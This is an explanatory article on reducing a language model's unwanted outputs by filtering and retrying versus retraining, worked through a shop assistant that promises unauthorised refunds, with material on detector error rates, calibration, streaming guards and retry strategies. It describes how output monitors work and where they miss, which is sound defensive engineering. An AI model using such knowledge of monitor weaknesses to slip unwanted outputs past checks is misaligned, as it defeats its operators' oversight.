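# Filtering and retrying a language model's outputs, compared with retraining the model

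## Filtering outputs and changing the model

A large language model is a program that writes text by choosing one short piece after another. It sometimes gives an answer its developer does not want, such as a false claim, an insult, or a promise that the company using it cannot keep. The developer can leave the model unchanged and add a check, which engineers call a guardrail, that decides whether the user receives each answer. If an answer fails the check, the system can generate another. The developer can instead retrain the model, changing the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes, until unwanted answers become rare. Retraining ranges from a short round of extra training to starting over on different data.

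Filtering and retrying reduce the number of bad answers that reach users by acting on the model's outputs, while retraining does so by changing the model itself. Understanding this difference requires knowing how a model arrives at an answer.

### How a model draws an answer

A model works on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed and runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

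P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network scores the vocabulary again, until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

A model assigns a probability to every possible text and, given a prompt, to every possible answer. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the network supplies a probability distribution, and that choosing a word from it is a separate decision with its own rules. High probability means typical rather than correct, because nothing in the training objective refers to the world. For example, an incorrect refund promise may still be typical of how support staff write.

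*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through a toy example about refunds. The text so far is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for an action. The table gives the tokens' scores and their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column shows the result of top-p sampling with p = 0.9 on the same scores.

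| Next token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.649 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 |

In plain sampling, the decoder picks each token with the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece, here "look up the order". Temperature, written T, divides the raw scores before softmax, so a low value lengthens the long pieces and a high value evens them out. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities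 reach p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. In the toy case, the first two tokens reach 0.839 and the third brings the total to 0.981, so top-p keeps three tokens and drops "deny the request". The group grows when many continuations are plausible and may shrink to a single token when one is very probable.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but this does not always produce the most probable text, or the best. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, reported that decoders built to maximise probability produced bland text or got stuck in repetitive loops. Plain sampling, by contrast, can pick implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates that the decoder is almost certain to pick at least one over 500 tokens, and every later token depends on it. A low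 temperature makes such tokens rarer but does not remove them, so developers usually combine temperature with top-p.

Retrying a failed output with the same prompt and weights can help only if sampling is random, because greedy decoding under the same numerical conditions produces the same output again. Developers can't always control that randomness, since the providers of some models set it themselves. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens) as settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude 5 Sonnet. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's developer forum, lists most of OpenAI's reasoning models as accepting no sampling settings either.

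### Discarding draws and changing the odds

A hypothetical support assistant for an online shop promises an unauthorised refund in 5% of its replies. This rate, measured before any check on the output, is called the base rate, p = 0.05. If the assistant writes 10,000 replies a day, it makes about 500 such promises. The 5% is an average over all requests, and the assistant probably makes these promises far more often to a furious customer with a late parcel than to someone asking about opening hours.

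Now put a perfect guardrail behind the assistant, one that rejects every unauthorised promise and nothing else, and let the system draw again from the same prompt until a reply passes. For a prompt with exactly the average rate, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, give the distribution of what comes out:

P_accepted(y) = P(y) / (total probability of all acceptable replies)

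The denominator here is 0.95, so an acceptable reply that had a probability of 1.9% now has 2%. Every other acceptable reply rises by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. The model itself has not changed, so a refund promise is as likely as before on the next request, and the guardrail would have to catch it again.

That guarantee takes extra computation because the system generates outputs that it then discards. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) states that the expected work is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing an acceptable output. The guarantee is also weaker with real detectors, which reject some acceptable outputs and pass some unacceptable ones, so "acceptable" means only that the detector passed the output.

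Retraining changes P itself. The new weights may reduce refund promises from 5% of draws to 1% before any check takes place. But they also produce every other reply, and no formula keeps the odds among the good ones fixed. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) describes a small-scale experiment that shows this difficulty. The researchers drew a million texts from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which took roughly 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 or so that contained the word "amazing". They set 500 aside for validation and trained the model further on the rest, tracking how often its new texts contained the word and how well it predicted the 500. They took the results as a hint that certain constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving the model far from where it began. The filter was the same kind as in the refund case, but it was applied once, to the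 training data, rather than on every request.

Constrained decoding falls between filtering outputs and retraining the model. At each step it forbids any token that would make it impossible to satisfy a formal rule, such as the grammar of a data format. The weights stay the same, but Parys and colleagues note that the method distorts the output distribution, because the decoder can commit to a beginning that the model would rarely have finished in a valid way. The method suits rules that a program can test on a half-written text, so it is poorly suited to a rule like "no unauthorised refund promises".

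### One request through a filtered system

In outline, a filtered system runs like this:

- prompt → generated reply → detector score → comparison with a threshold
- score below the threshold → delivery to the user
- score at or above the threshold → another attempt, or the fallback when no attempts remain

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel came two weeks late and asks for a refund. The system combines the message with the shop's instructions and returns policy to form the prompt. The model generates an apology and a statement that the full amount is on its way to the customer's card, although nobody has approved a refund. Before the customer receives the reply, the detector, the part of the guardrail that labels outputs, gives it a score of 0.91.

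In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) write this decision in its usual form, in which the filter rejects a reply y if its score t(y) is at least the threshold τ and lets it pass otherwise. They set τ at 0.5 in their experiments. At that threshold, the filter rejects the refund promise and the system generates another reply. The second reply apologises and says that the returns team will look at the request. It scores 0.08, so the customer receives it. If every attempt had failed, the system would have used the fallback, perhaps a fixed message or a transfer to a human colleague.

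The detector can be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a second model that acts as judge. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat each of these as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns "block" or "pass". Always returning "block" would stop every refund promise, and always returning "pass" would let every good reply through, but it is hard to do both with one function.

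Systems also differ in what they do after rejecting an output. In the code examples of OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the system replaces any reply that scores 3 or higher with a fixed apology, without retrying. For malformed data, OpenAI suggests retrying or failing gracefully. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that feeds the reasons for the rejection into the next attempt. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) can fall back on a cautious answer based on the available information. It logs the cause each time because different teams handle timeouts and policy gaps.

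All this assumes that the system holds back the reply until a filter has checked it. Many chat products instead stream text to the screen as the model writes it, so the user has already seen the reply by the time a filter can check the finished version. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a detector for streamed text that scores each token as it arrives, so the system can cut the reply off midway, although the user will already have read the beginning.

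### One round of retraining

Retraining changes the model before the customer writes. The developer of the support assistant would collect conversations in which it promised refunds, and write or select better replies to the same messages. The developer would also include ordinary conversations, including some where a refund was due, because otherwise the model may learn to avoid the subject altogether. A training run then adjusts the weights. The developer tests the new model on messages that were not in the training data, counting refund promises and checking that it still does well what the old model did well. If the results are good enough, the developer replaces the old weights with the new ones for all users. Otherwise, the developer revises the training data and tries again.

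Ball and Haupt's study is an example of a small round of retraining, which they used to make a filter work better. They assembled 7,880 prompts: 4,000 attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 openly harmful questions. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights for a single pass over these prompts, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. GPT-4.1 then scored answers to unseen prompts for helpfulness and harmfulness. The filter stayed on during this test, and a blocked answer counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

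Deployment can be gradual. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes large shadow tests, in which a candidate model answers real traffic but users don't see its replies.

Developers can change a model through training in several ways. The earliest is to remove unwanted kinds of documents from the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model then has little unwanted text to imitate. This requires a new pretraining run, which is impractical for most companies that only use a model.

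Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing model to imitate example answers. For the shop, these would be replies that handle a complaint without promising money.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method that trains the model directly on the pairs. For the shop, a pair might be two apologies that differ only in whether they promise a refund.

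In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers during training, a scoring program rewards or penalises them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The scoring program may be a detector like those used in guardrails, or a reward model previously trained on human preferences. Preference data and reinforcement learning are therefore often used together.

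### What the developer has to find out

To decide what to do, the shop's developer needs to know how often the refund promises occur in real traffic, not only in a test set, and whether they are spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few kinds. The harm of a single promise matters as much as the rate. In OpenAI's guide, some misses are acceptable for a pet-advice assistant, where the worst outcome is that someone buys a less suitable breed of dog, but the guide recommends much stricter settings against users who try to hijack a model. An unauthorised refund probably falls between those cases, but that depends on the sums involved and on whether the shop must honour what its assistant wrote.

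The choice between filtering and retraining also depends on who controls the weights. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes a system whose developers run open-weight models on their own servers, so they could train all the weights to follow their policy. A shop that rents a model through another company's interface has only the training options that company sells, which may be none. The choice also depends on whether the promises have to stop this afternoon or by the next release.

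## Defining the unwanted output and testing the detector

Before a developer can filter refund promises or train the model not to make them, someone has to write a definition of which replies count as refund promises. The next steps, in order, are to measure the base rate on real traffic, label a test set, choose a detector and set its threshold. The developer has to test again after any change to the model.

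### A definition that two people apply alike

Two people using the rule "no unauthorised refund promises" to label a hundred replies may disagree about whether "you should get your money back within a week" counts as a promise. A usable definition settles such cases in advance. The shop might define a reply as bad if an ordinary customer would take it as a commitment to pay money back and the order record shows no approval for that amount. It would then list borderline examples with their verdicts, such as vouchers, replacement parcels and "you may be eligible for a refund".

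*trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses a refund policy of this kind. The policy's eight numbered rules require a retailer's agent to confirm eligibility before moving money, to refund exactly the authorised amount and to escalate when the customer is not eligible. To catch violations of rules like these, a detector needs the result of the eligibility check as well as the agent's reply, because "Your refund of $40 is on its way" can be correct for one order and a violation for another.

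Explicit boundaries also help when the judge is a model. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that approve or stop a programming agent's actions. Under broad rules, the models were inconsistent about which actions to stop. Adding definitions and examples improved detection and reduced false alarms, and three strong models kept most of the gain when prose replaced the examples. The added information therefore seems to matter more than its format.

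To check the definition, two annotators label the same replies without conferring. Their raw percentage of agreement is misleading when bad replies are rare, because two people who each marked 5% of replies at random would still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 replies as bad, and 40 of those replies are the same. They agree on 98% of replies, but kappa is only 0.79, and each annotator rejects a fifth of the other's marks. The developer should read the disputed replies and rewrite the definition to cover them. Discarding those replies would make the test set easier than the real traffic.

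Some disagreements about what counts as unwanted output are about policy, and no wording of the definition will settle them for everyone. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open guard models that label text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label is for text that could be judged safe or unsafe depending on the application. A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

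### The base rate and the test set

The base rate has to come from a random sample of unfiltered replies, labelled by hand. If 50 replies in a sample of 1,000 are bad, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. If only 5 are bad, it runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so measuring a rare fault precisely takes a much larger sample. Searching the logs for "refund" is quicker, but it misses promises that don't use the word.

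The test set needs a different mix. Fifty bad replies are too few to measure what share the detector catches, so the developer might collect 200, along with 1,000 good ones. The good ones should include near-misses, which are acceptable replies that share the vocabulary of bad ones, such as a refund that the returns team has approved, a polite refusal or an explanation of the returns policy. Without them, a detector that flags the word "refund" would score well. The Qwen team used the same idea in its training data, pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger.

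The test should also vary the customer's message while keeping the reply fixed. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of replies that Qwen3Guard flagged was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. Two other guards, which have a separate template for judging replies, showed almost no rise. The shop would put the same apology after a calm question and after a furious complaint.

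### What the error rates mean for a flag

The test yields two rates. Sensitivity, s, is the share of bad replies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of good replies that it flags. Suppose the shop tests its detector on 200 bad and 1,000 good replies and finds s = 90% and f = 2%. The estimate of s is then uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and the estimate of f by about one.

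Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged reply is really bad. That is the detector's precision, and it also depends on the base rate p:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows how the same detector performs on 10,000 replies at three base rates. The first rate, 50%, is that of a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies.

| | p = 50% | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
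| Bad replies | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Bad replies flagged | 4,500 | 450 | 45 |
| Bad replies missed | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Good replies flagged | 100 | 190 | 199 |
| Share of all replies flagged | 46% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Precision | 98% | 70% | 18% |

If the system retries every flagged reply, the first round of retries at a 5% base rate requires 640 extra generations a day, 190 of which replace replies that were fine. At 0.5%, it requires 244, of which 199 are unnecessary. The number of unnecessary retries barely changes as the promises become rarer, because nearly all replies are good at both rates. If a developer retrains the model to make fewer promises and keeps the old filter, precision will therefore fall sharply even if the detector works as well as before. To bring precision back to 70% at the lower base rate without losing sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2%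 to about 0.19%.

Low precision may be tolerable when the system retries flagged replies, since most customers receive another acceptable reply a little later. It is harder to accept when the system replaces every flagged reply with a fixed apology. False alarms also tend to cluster. Customers with approved refunds need replies that mention refunds, so the detector may flag a second attempt for the same reason as the first.

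*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* notes that when 23 rules are checked on every action, a few false alarms per rule add up to many interruptions. If each rule flagged 1% of good actions by mistake and the errors were independent, about 21% of good actions would trigger at least one alarm.

### Rules, trained classifiers and judges

The simplest detector is a list of phrases or patterns. It would catch "I have refunded you" but miss "the full amount is on its way to your card". Rules work best for content with a fixed form, such as a sum of money larger than the approved one.

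A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can cope with paraphrase, but a ready-made one may have learned the wrong rule. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents guard models for rules that users write themselves, and gives refund offers as an example of a harm far outside the fixed categories of guards such as LlamaGuard. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that existing safety guards failed to transfer to checking policy compliance, and that a 4-billion-weight classifier trained for that task did better than much larger general models. The shop would probably have to train its own classifier and retrain it when the returns policy changed.

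A language-model judge reads the policy in its prompt, so changing the policy means editing text. But *LPG* (2026), a paper on guards that accept written policies, found that reordering the policies could shift the accuracy of fast guards by up to 7.4 percentage points. Guards that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate but ran over ten times slower. *AdaGuard* (2026) proposes a guard that writes out reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be hard to judge.

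| Detector | Accuracy | Latency | Cost | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | High on fixed wording, poor on paraphrase | Usually under a millisecond | Negligible | Edit the list |
| Trained classifier | 90.1% on a policy benchmark (*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*) | 22.5 milliseconds per example in the same test | Labelling and training, then little per check | New labels and another training run |
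| Language-model judge | Varies with the model and the written definition | Under 3 seconds for 95% of requests with 19 of 23 models (*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*) | At most $0.50 per thousand requests for nine of those models | Edit the prompt and test again |

Checking all of the shop's 10,000 daily replies would cost $5 at $0.50 per thousand. The delay may matter more, since a customer waits for the check on every reply, including the good ones.

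The developers of GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot for questions about its services, faced this choice in July 2024. Their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), explains that adversarial testing had exposed problems that they did not believe they could solve by rewriting the prompt. They considered three designs:

- Separate language-model calls, one for each guardrail, would be transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive, and they would use up more of the provider's rate limit.
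- A single call with a combined prompt would save time and tokens, but it would be less transparent, and a complex prompt might fail.
- A fine-tuned model, trained on many synthetic question-and-answer examples, offered accuracy and tailored responses, but it needed a large training set and retraining.

They chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer, with one general message shown to users when an answer failed the check. In their tests this gave good accuracy and used fewer resources than separate calls or their preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5. They also had a deadline to meet for a live pilot. Because they stopped work on fine-tuning, they expected to have no evidence-based comparison with it. The single call is therefore supported as a practical choice for a pilot, but it remains unclear which design was more accurate. They planned to watch false positives in particular,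 since these would restrict what users could do, and they accepted some misses because the pilot was closed to the public.

### Scores and the threshold

A lower threshold catches more bad replies but also flags more good ones. The developer should set the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure s and f on another, because a threshold tuned to particular examples performs better on them than on new ones.

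A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the reply is bad only if the detector is calibrated, that is, if about 91% of the replies with that score are bad. Expected calibration error measures how far the detector is from being calibrated. It groups predictions by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the groups.

Even a calibrated score depends on the base rate in the data used to calibrate it. If the shop's detector was calibrated on equal numbers of good and bad replies, the developer has to multiply the odds by p / (1 − p), where p is the fraction of replies that are bad in actual use. A score of 0.91 corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. If 5% of replies are bad, the adjusted odds are about 0.53 to 1, or a 35% chance that the reply is bad. If 0.5% are bad, the chance is about 5%.

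The shop can then weigh the corrected probability against costs. Suppose a missed promise costs the shop $30 on average, a retry costs 10 cents in computation and waiting, and a transfer to a human costs $3. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a promise exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss it prevents. The thresholds are therefore 0.3% for a retry and 10% for a transfer, if either one reliably prevents the loss. For the reply with a score of 0.91, a retry is worthwhile at both base rates, but a transfer is worthwhile only at the higher one.

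Lek and colleagues built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, whose scores are closer to real probabilities. Most guards read a text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard uses a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides parts of the reply and compares how well each label explains the missing words:

score = log P(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log P(reply | prompt, safe)

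A positive score favours the label "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated than the 8-billion-weight Qwen3Guard, with an expected calibration error of 0.0875 against 0.1384, averaged over seven test sets. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of prompts and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 20%.

The researchers ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which flags borderline cases, and this weakens the comparison. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, they report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 77.6 for LLaDA-Guard and 68.9 for Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the same 68.9 in strict mode but 82.8 in loose mode. Qwen3Guard also scored slightly better on a measure that averages over all thresholds, so part of LLaDA-Guard's lead comes from the two guards' default thresholds.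 LLaDA-Guard also needs more computation, because it scores three masked versions of the text under each label, while an ordinary guard needs one pass. Its developers did not test it on custom policies such as the shop's.

Written reasoning can make a judge's scores less useful for setting a threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared models that reason before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. Reasoning raised overall accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts triggered an alarm, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. If the shop's detector performed the same way, it would catch 69 of the day's 500 refund promises with reasoning and 200 without it.

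The cause was overconfidence. In one example, the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Because the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, no threshold could remove the false alarms without also removing many correct detections. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number did not solve the problem. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 30.6% of unsafe texts at the 1% limit when it answered without reasoning and the researchers used the probability of its verdict token. With stated confidence, it caught 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with reasoning.

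The effect varies by task. On a set of questions about Covid, where reasoning already produced few false alarms, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its scores from the two modes raised the share caught to 79.2%. The models in the study are old, so a developer should repeat the comparison with the current judge, at a false-positive rate acceptable for the product.

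### Checking a finished answer or a stream

Checking a whole reply before showing it adds delay, but checking text as it streams is harder because the detector has to judge unfinished sentences. "We will refund you in full" looks like a promise until the sentence continues "if the returns team approves your request". The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which labels each token as it arrives, scored about two points lower than the version that reads whole answers. Because it makes hundreds of judgements per reply, any of which could be a false alarm, it flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

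A developer could instead send the reply so far to a whole-answer detector at intervals. The Qwen team simulated this with a check every 32 tokens. Each check starts again from the beginning, so for a 320-token reply the detector would run ten times and read 1,760 tokens, while the streaming version would read each of the 320 tokens once.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a detector called StreamGuard to predict from a partial reply how unsafe the finished reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in the training data, they had other models write possible continuations, scored the completed texts with a guard model and used the average score as the training target. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest version intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, intervened late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard model missed 7.9%. A more aggressive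 variant of StreamGuard raised on-time detection to 95.1% but wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless near-misses, up from 4.5%.

In this test, a detection is "on time" if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. That may be early enough to stop a set of dangerous instructions, but a refund promise can be complete in one sentence. The shop would do better to hold back each sentence until the detector has passed it, or to check whole replies when the conversation is about money.

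A detector can also read the model's internal activations. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, trained small classifiers on these activations to predict whether the model's upcoming answer would be harmful. They argue that input filters block too much because they don't account for the model's likely response, which is often a refusal or a warning. Their method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model through an API could not normally use it.

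### Testing again after a change

A new model may phrase its promises in ways the old test set doesn't contain. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models and found several overconfident. Lek and colleagues cite it as evidence that guards are less well calibrated when the replies come from a different model. Adjusting the scores afterwards helped only partly. On one adversarial test, the best of three methods reduced the first Llama Guard's calibration error on replies from 30.8% to 19.0%.

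Retraining against the detector's own verdicts needs care, because the bad replies that remain may be mainly ones the detector misses. The Qwen team trained a small model with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as part of the reward, then evaluated it with two other judges. One judge rated 98.1% of the model's replies safe and the other rated 86.5% safe. Only human labels could show which figure is more accurate.

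The new test therefore has to include replies that the detector passed. At the shop's original rates, about 0.5% of passed replies still contain a refund promise, so an annotator who reads 1,000 of them should find about five that do.

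## What to do when an output is rejected

The developer must decide what the system does with a rejected reply, and the options range from logging the rejection to handing the conversation to someone else. *Validator OnFail Actions*, a documentation page for Guardrails AI's library for checking model outputs, lists eight ready-made actions. The library calls a detector a validator, and each validator has its own action, so one system can mask a card number and block a promise of a refund.

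The table lists seven basic actions, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Action | Name in the library | What the model sees next | Extra cost | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | noop | Nothing | Almost none | Harmless faults, or a detector on trial |
| Repair by rule | fix, filter | Nothing | Almost none | Faults with a fixed form, such as a card number |
| Block | refrain, exception | Nothing | The user gets no answer | Faults worse than silence |
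| Resample | None | The original prompt | A full generation and check | Faults that occur by chance |
| Re-ask | reask, fix_reask | The prompt, the error message and often the rejected text | A full generation from a longer prompt | Faults the model can correct once it has the message |
| Backtrack | None | The prompt and the good beginning of the reply | Part of a generation | A bad phrase in a good reply |
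| Fall back | custom, or code that handles an exception | Another model may see the prompt | A second model or a person's time | Faults that survive the retries |

### Logging, repairing and blocking

With logging only, the system delivers the reply and records the failure. The shop could run its refund detector this way for a week and review the replies it would have blocked before letting it block any. But logging is also the library's default. According to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator with no action set returns the original text and marks it as failed. If a developer installs the detector and forgets to set an action, customers will still receive all 500 refund promises a day.

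In repair by rule, a program edits the text. For example, the library's detector for personal data can replace a name and an email address with placeholders. This is fast and the result is predictable, but it works only if the rest of the text still makes sense after the edit. In the documentation's toy example, the repair turns "damn you!" into "you!". If the shop deleted the sentence "The full amount is on its way to your card", the next sentence might still be "It should arrive by Friday", with nothing for "It" to refer to. The filter action is a variant for structured data that removes only the field that failed.

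Blocking withholds the reply. The library's refrain action returns nothing, and its exception action raises an error for the developer's code to handle. If the shop blocked flagged replies and did nothing else, 190 customers a day would miss a good answer because its detector flagged the reply by mistake.

Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends raising exceptions in complex applications, because the code can then handle each failed validator differently. Of the actions on that page, only logging and exceptions work with streamed text. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may delay a stream while it runs additional checks on a user who may be violating its policies, so that no text appears if the checks fail.

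### Resampling, re-asking and backtracking

To resample, the system discards the rejected reply and sends the same prompt again, with no mention of the failure. This works when the fault is rare for that prompt. If the assistant promises a refund in 5% of its replies to a certain message, a second reply will probably be fine, but if it does so in 90% of them, the second will probably fail too.

None of the eight actions is plain resampling, so the developer has to catch the exception and call the model again. The library does retry automatically when the provider's server fails or the model returns data with the wrong structure, but not when the model promises a refund.

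To re-ask, the system adds a message about what was wrong. In the toy example, Guardrails AI generates a message that quotes the output and lists both banned words. Re-asking suits faults that the model could not have avoided with the original prompt, such as exceeding a refund limit that the prompt never stated. The fix_reask action tries a repair first and re-asks only if the repaired text still fails. The num_reasks setting limits the number of re-asks. It does not count the first attempt, so a retry budget of k attempts corresponds to k − 1 re-asks.

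A re-asked reply can pass the detector and still fail the user. In one demonstration, Guardrails AI asks a model to make up a person and an email address, with the personal-data detector switched on. After one re-ask, the validated answer contains only placeholders for the name and address. The shop's assistant could also pass the check but fail customers if the error message led it to avoid refunds altogether, even when the returns team had approved them.

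Backtracking keeps the part of the reply before the fault. The detector has to find the token where the unwanted passage begins. The system then deletes everything from that token on, lowers the token's probability or forbids it, and lets the model continue. For example, if the reply is "I'm sorry that your parcel was late. The full amount is on its way," and the promise of money is unwanted, the system would delete the second sentence. The model would then continue from the prompt and the apology, without the promise in its context.

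Backtracking avoids generating the apology again, but the developer needs control over decoding, which many rented models do not offer. The part the system keeps can also cause the fault. If the reply had started with "Good news!", almost every natural continuation would be a promise, and the system would have to go back further. Like constrained decoding, backtracking changes the relative odds of the good replies, because the system never redraws the beginning. It works best for faults confined to a few words, such as the overused phrases that a program called the Antislop sampler removes.

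### A bounded retry with a fallback

The following pseudocode combines these actions. The retry budget k counts all attempts, including the first.

```
answer(request, k):
    prompt = request
    for attempt = 1 to k:
        reply = generate(prompt)         # hold back any tool calls
        if provider_stopped(reply):
            break                        # go straight to the fallback
        verdict = detector(request, reply)
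        log(request, reply, verdict)
        if verdict.score < threshold:
            return reply
        if verdict.has_new_information:
            prompt = request + correction(verdict)   # re-ask
        else:
            prompt = request                         # resample
    return fallback(request)
```

The code rebuilds the prompt from the original request for each retry. Otherwise rejected replies would pile up in the context, where the model could copy them or even get stuck in a loop. For the same reason, the application should store only the delivered reply in the conversation history.

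Discarding an output doesn't undo actions the model has already taken through tool calls. For example, if the model makes a payment before the detector has run, rejecting its reply won't reverse the payment.

If the fallback is another model's answer rather than a fixed message, that answer has to pass the detector too.

### Whether the error message helps

Two studies from 2023 cast doubt on the value of having a model correct its own work. Olausson and colleagues found that self-repair, in which a model corrects its failed program, was often no better than drawing more independent programs on the same sampling budget. Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to correct itself without telling it whether its answer was right often made the answer worse. Some of the gains reported in earlier work had come from using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

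Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of seeing the error message from the effect of having another attempt. He gave 378 short programming tasks to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Each model wrote one program per task. If the program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8, under one of four conditions. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end.

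| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Resampling performed best with the two smaller models and was statistically tied with the best condition at 7B. It also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. The test output included the failing input, the expected value and the value the program had produced, but it gave no detectable advantage over the bare notice.

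Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Lengthening the prompt with solved examples from other tasks did no measurable harm, so prompt length was probably not the cause.

The penalty for showing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts improved. Across six model configurations from two families, it ranged from 13.8 percentage points for a model that initially solved 20% of tasks to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A much stronger current model may therefore lose little or nothing, but the experiment covered only short programs and models of up to 7 billion weights. The test output appeared to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but that comparison includes any benefit from simply trying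 again. For a model of any size, developers can test whether error messages help by comparing retries that include them with the same number of fresh draws.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports a similar comparison on mathematics, using 150 questions from each of two benchmarks and general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of the same three sizes. It compares seven prompting methods with repeated sampling at the same number of generated tokens, including those spent on critiques and reflections. No method was reliably better than repeated sampling. With the 7B model, two methods that rewrite an answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower.

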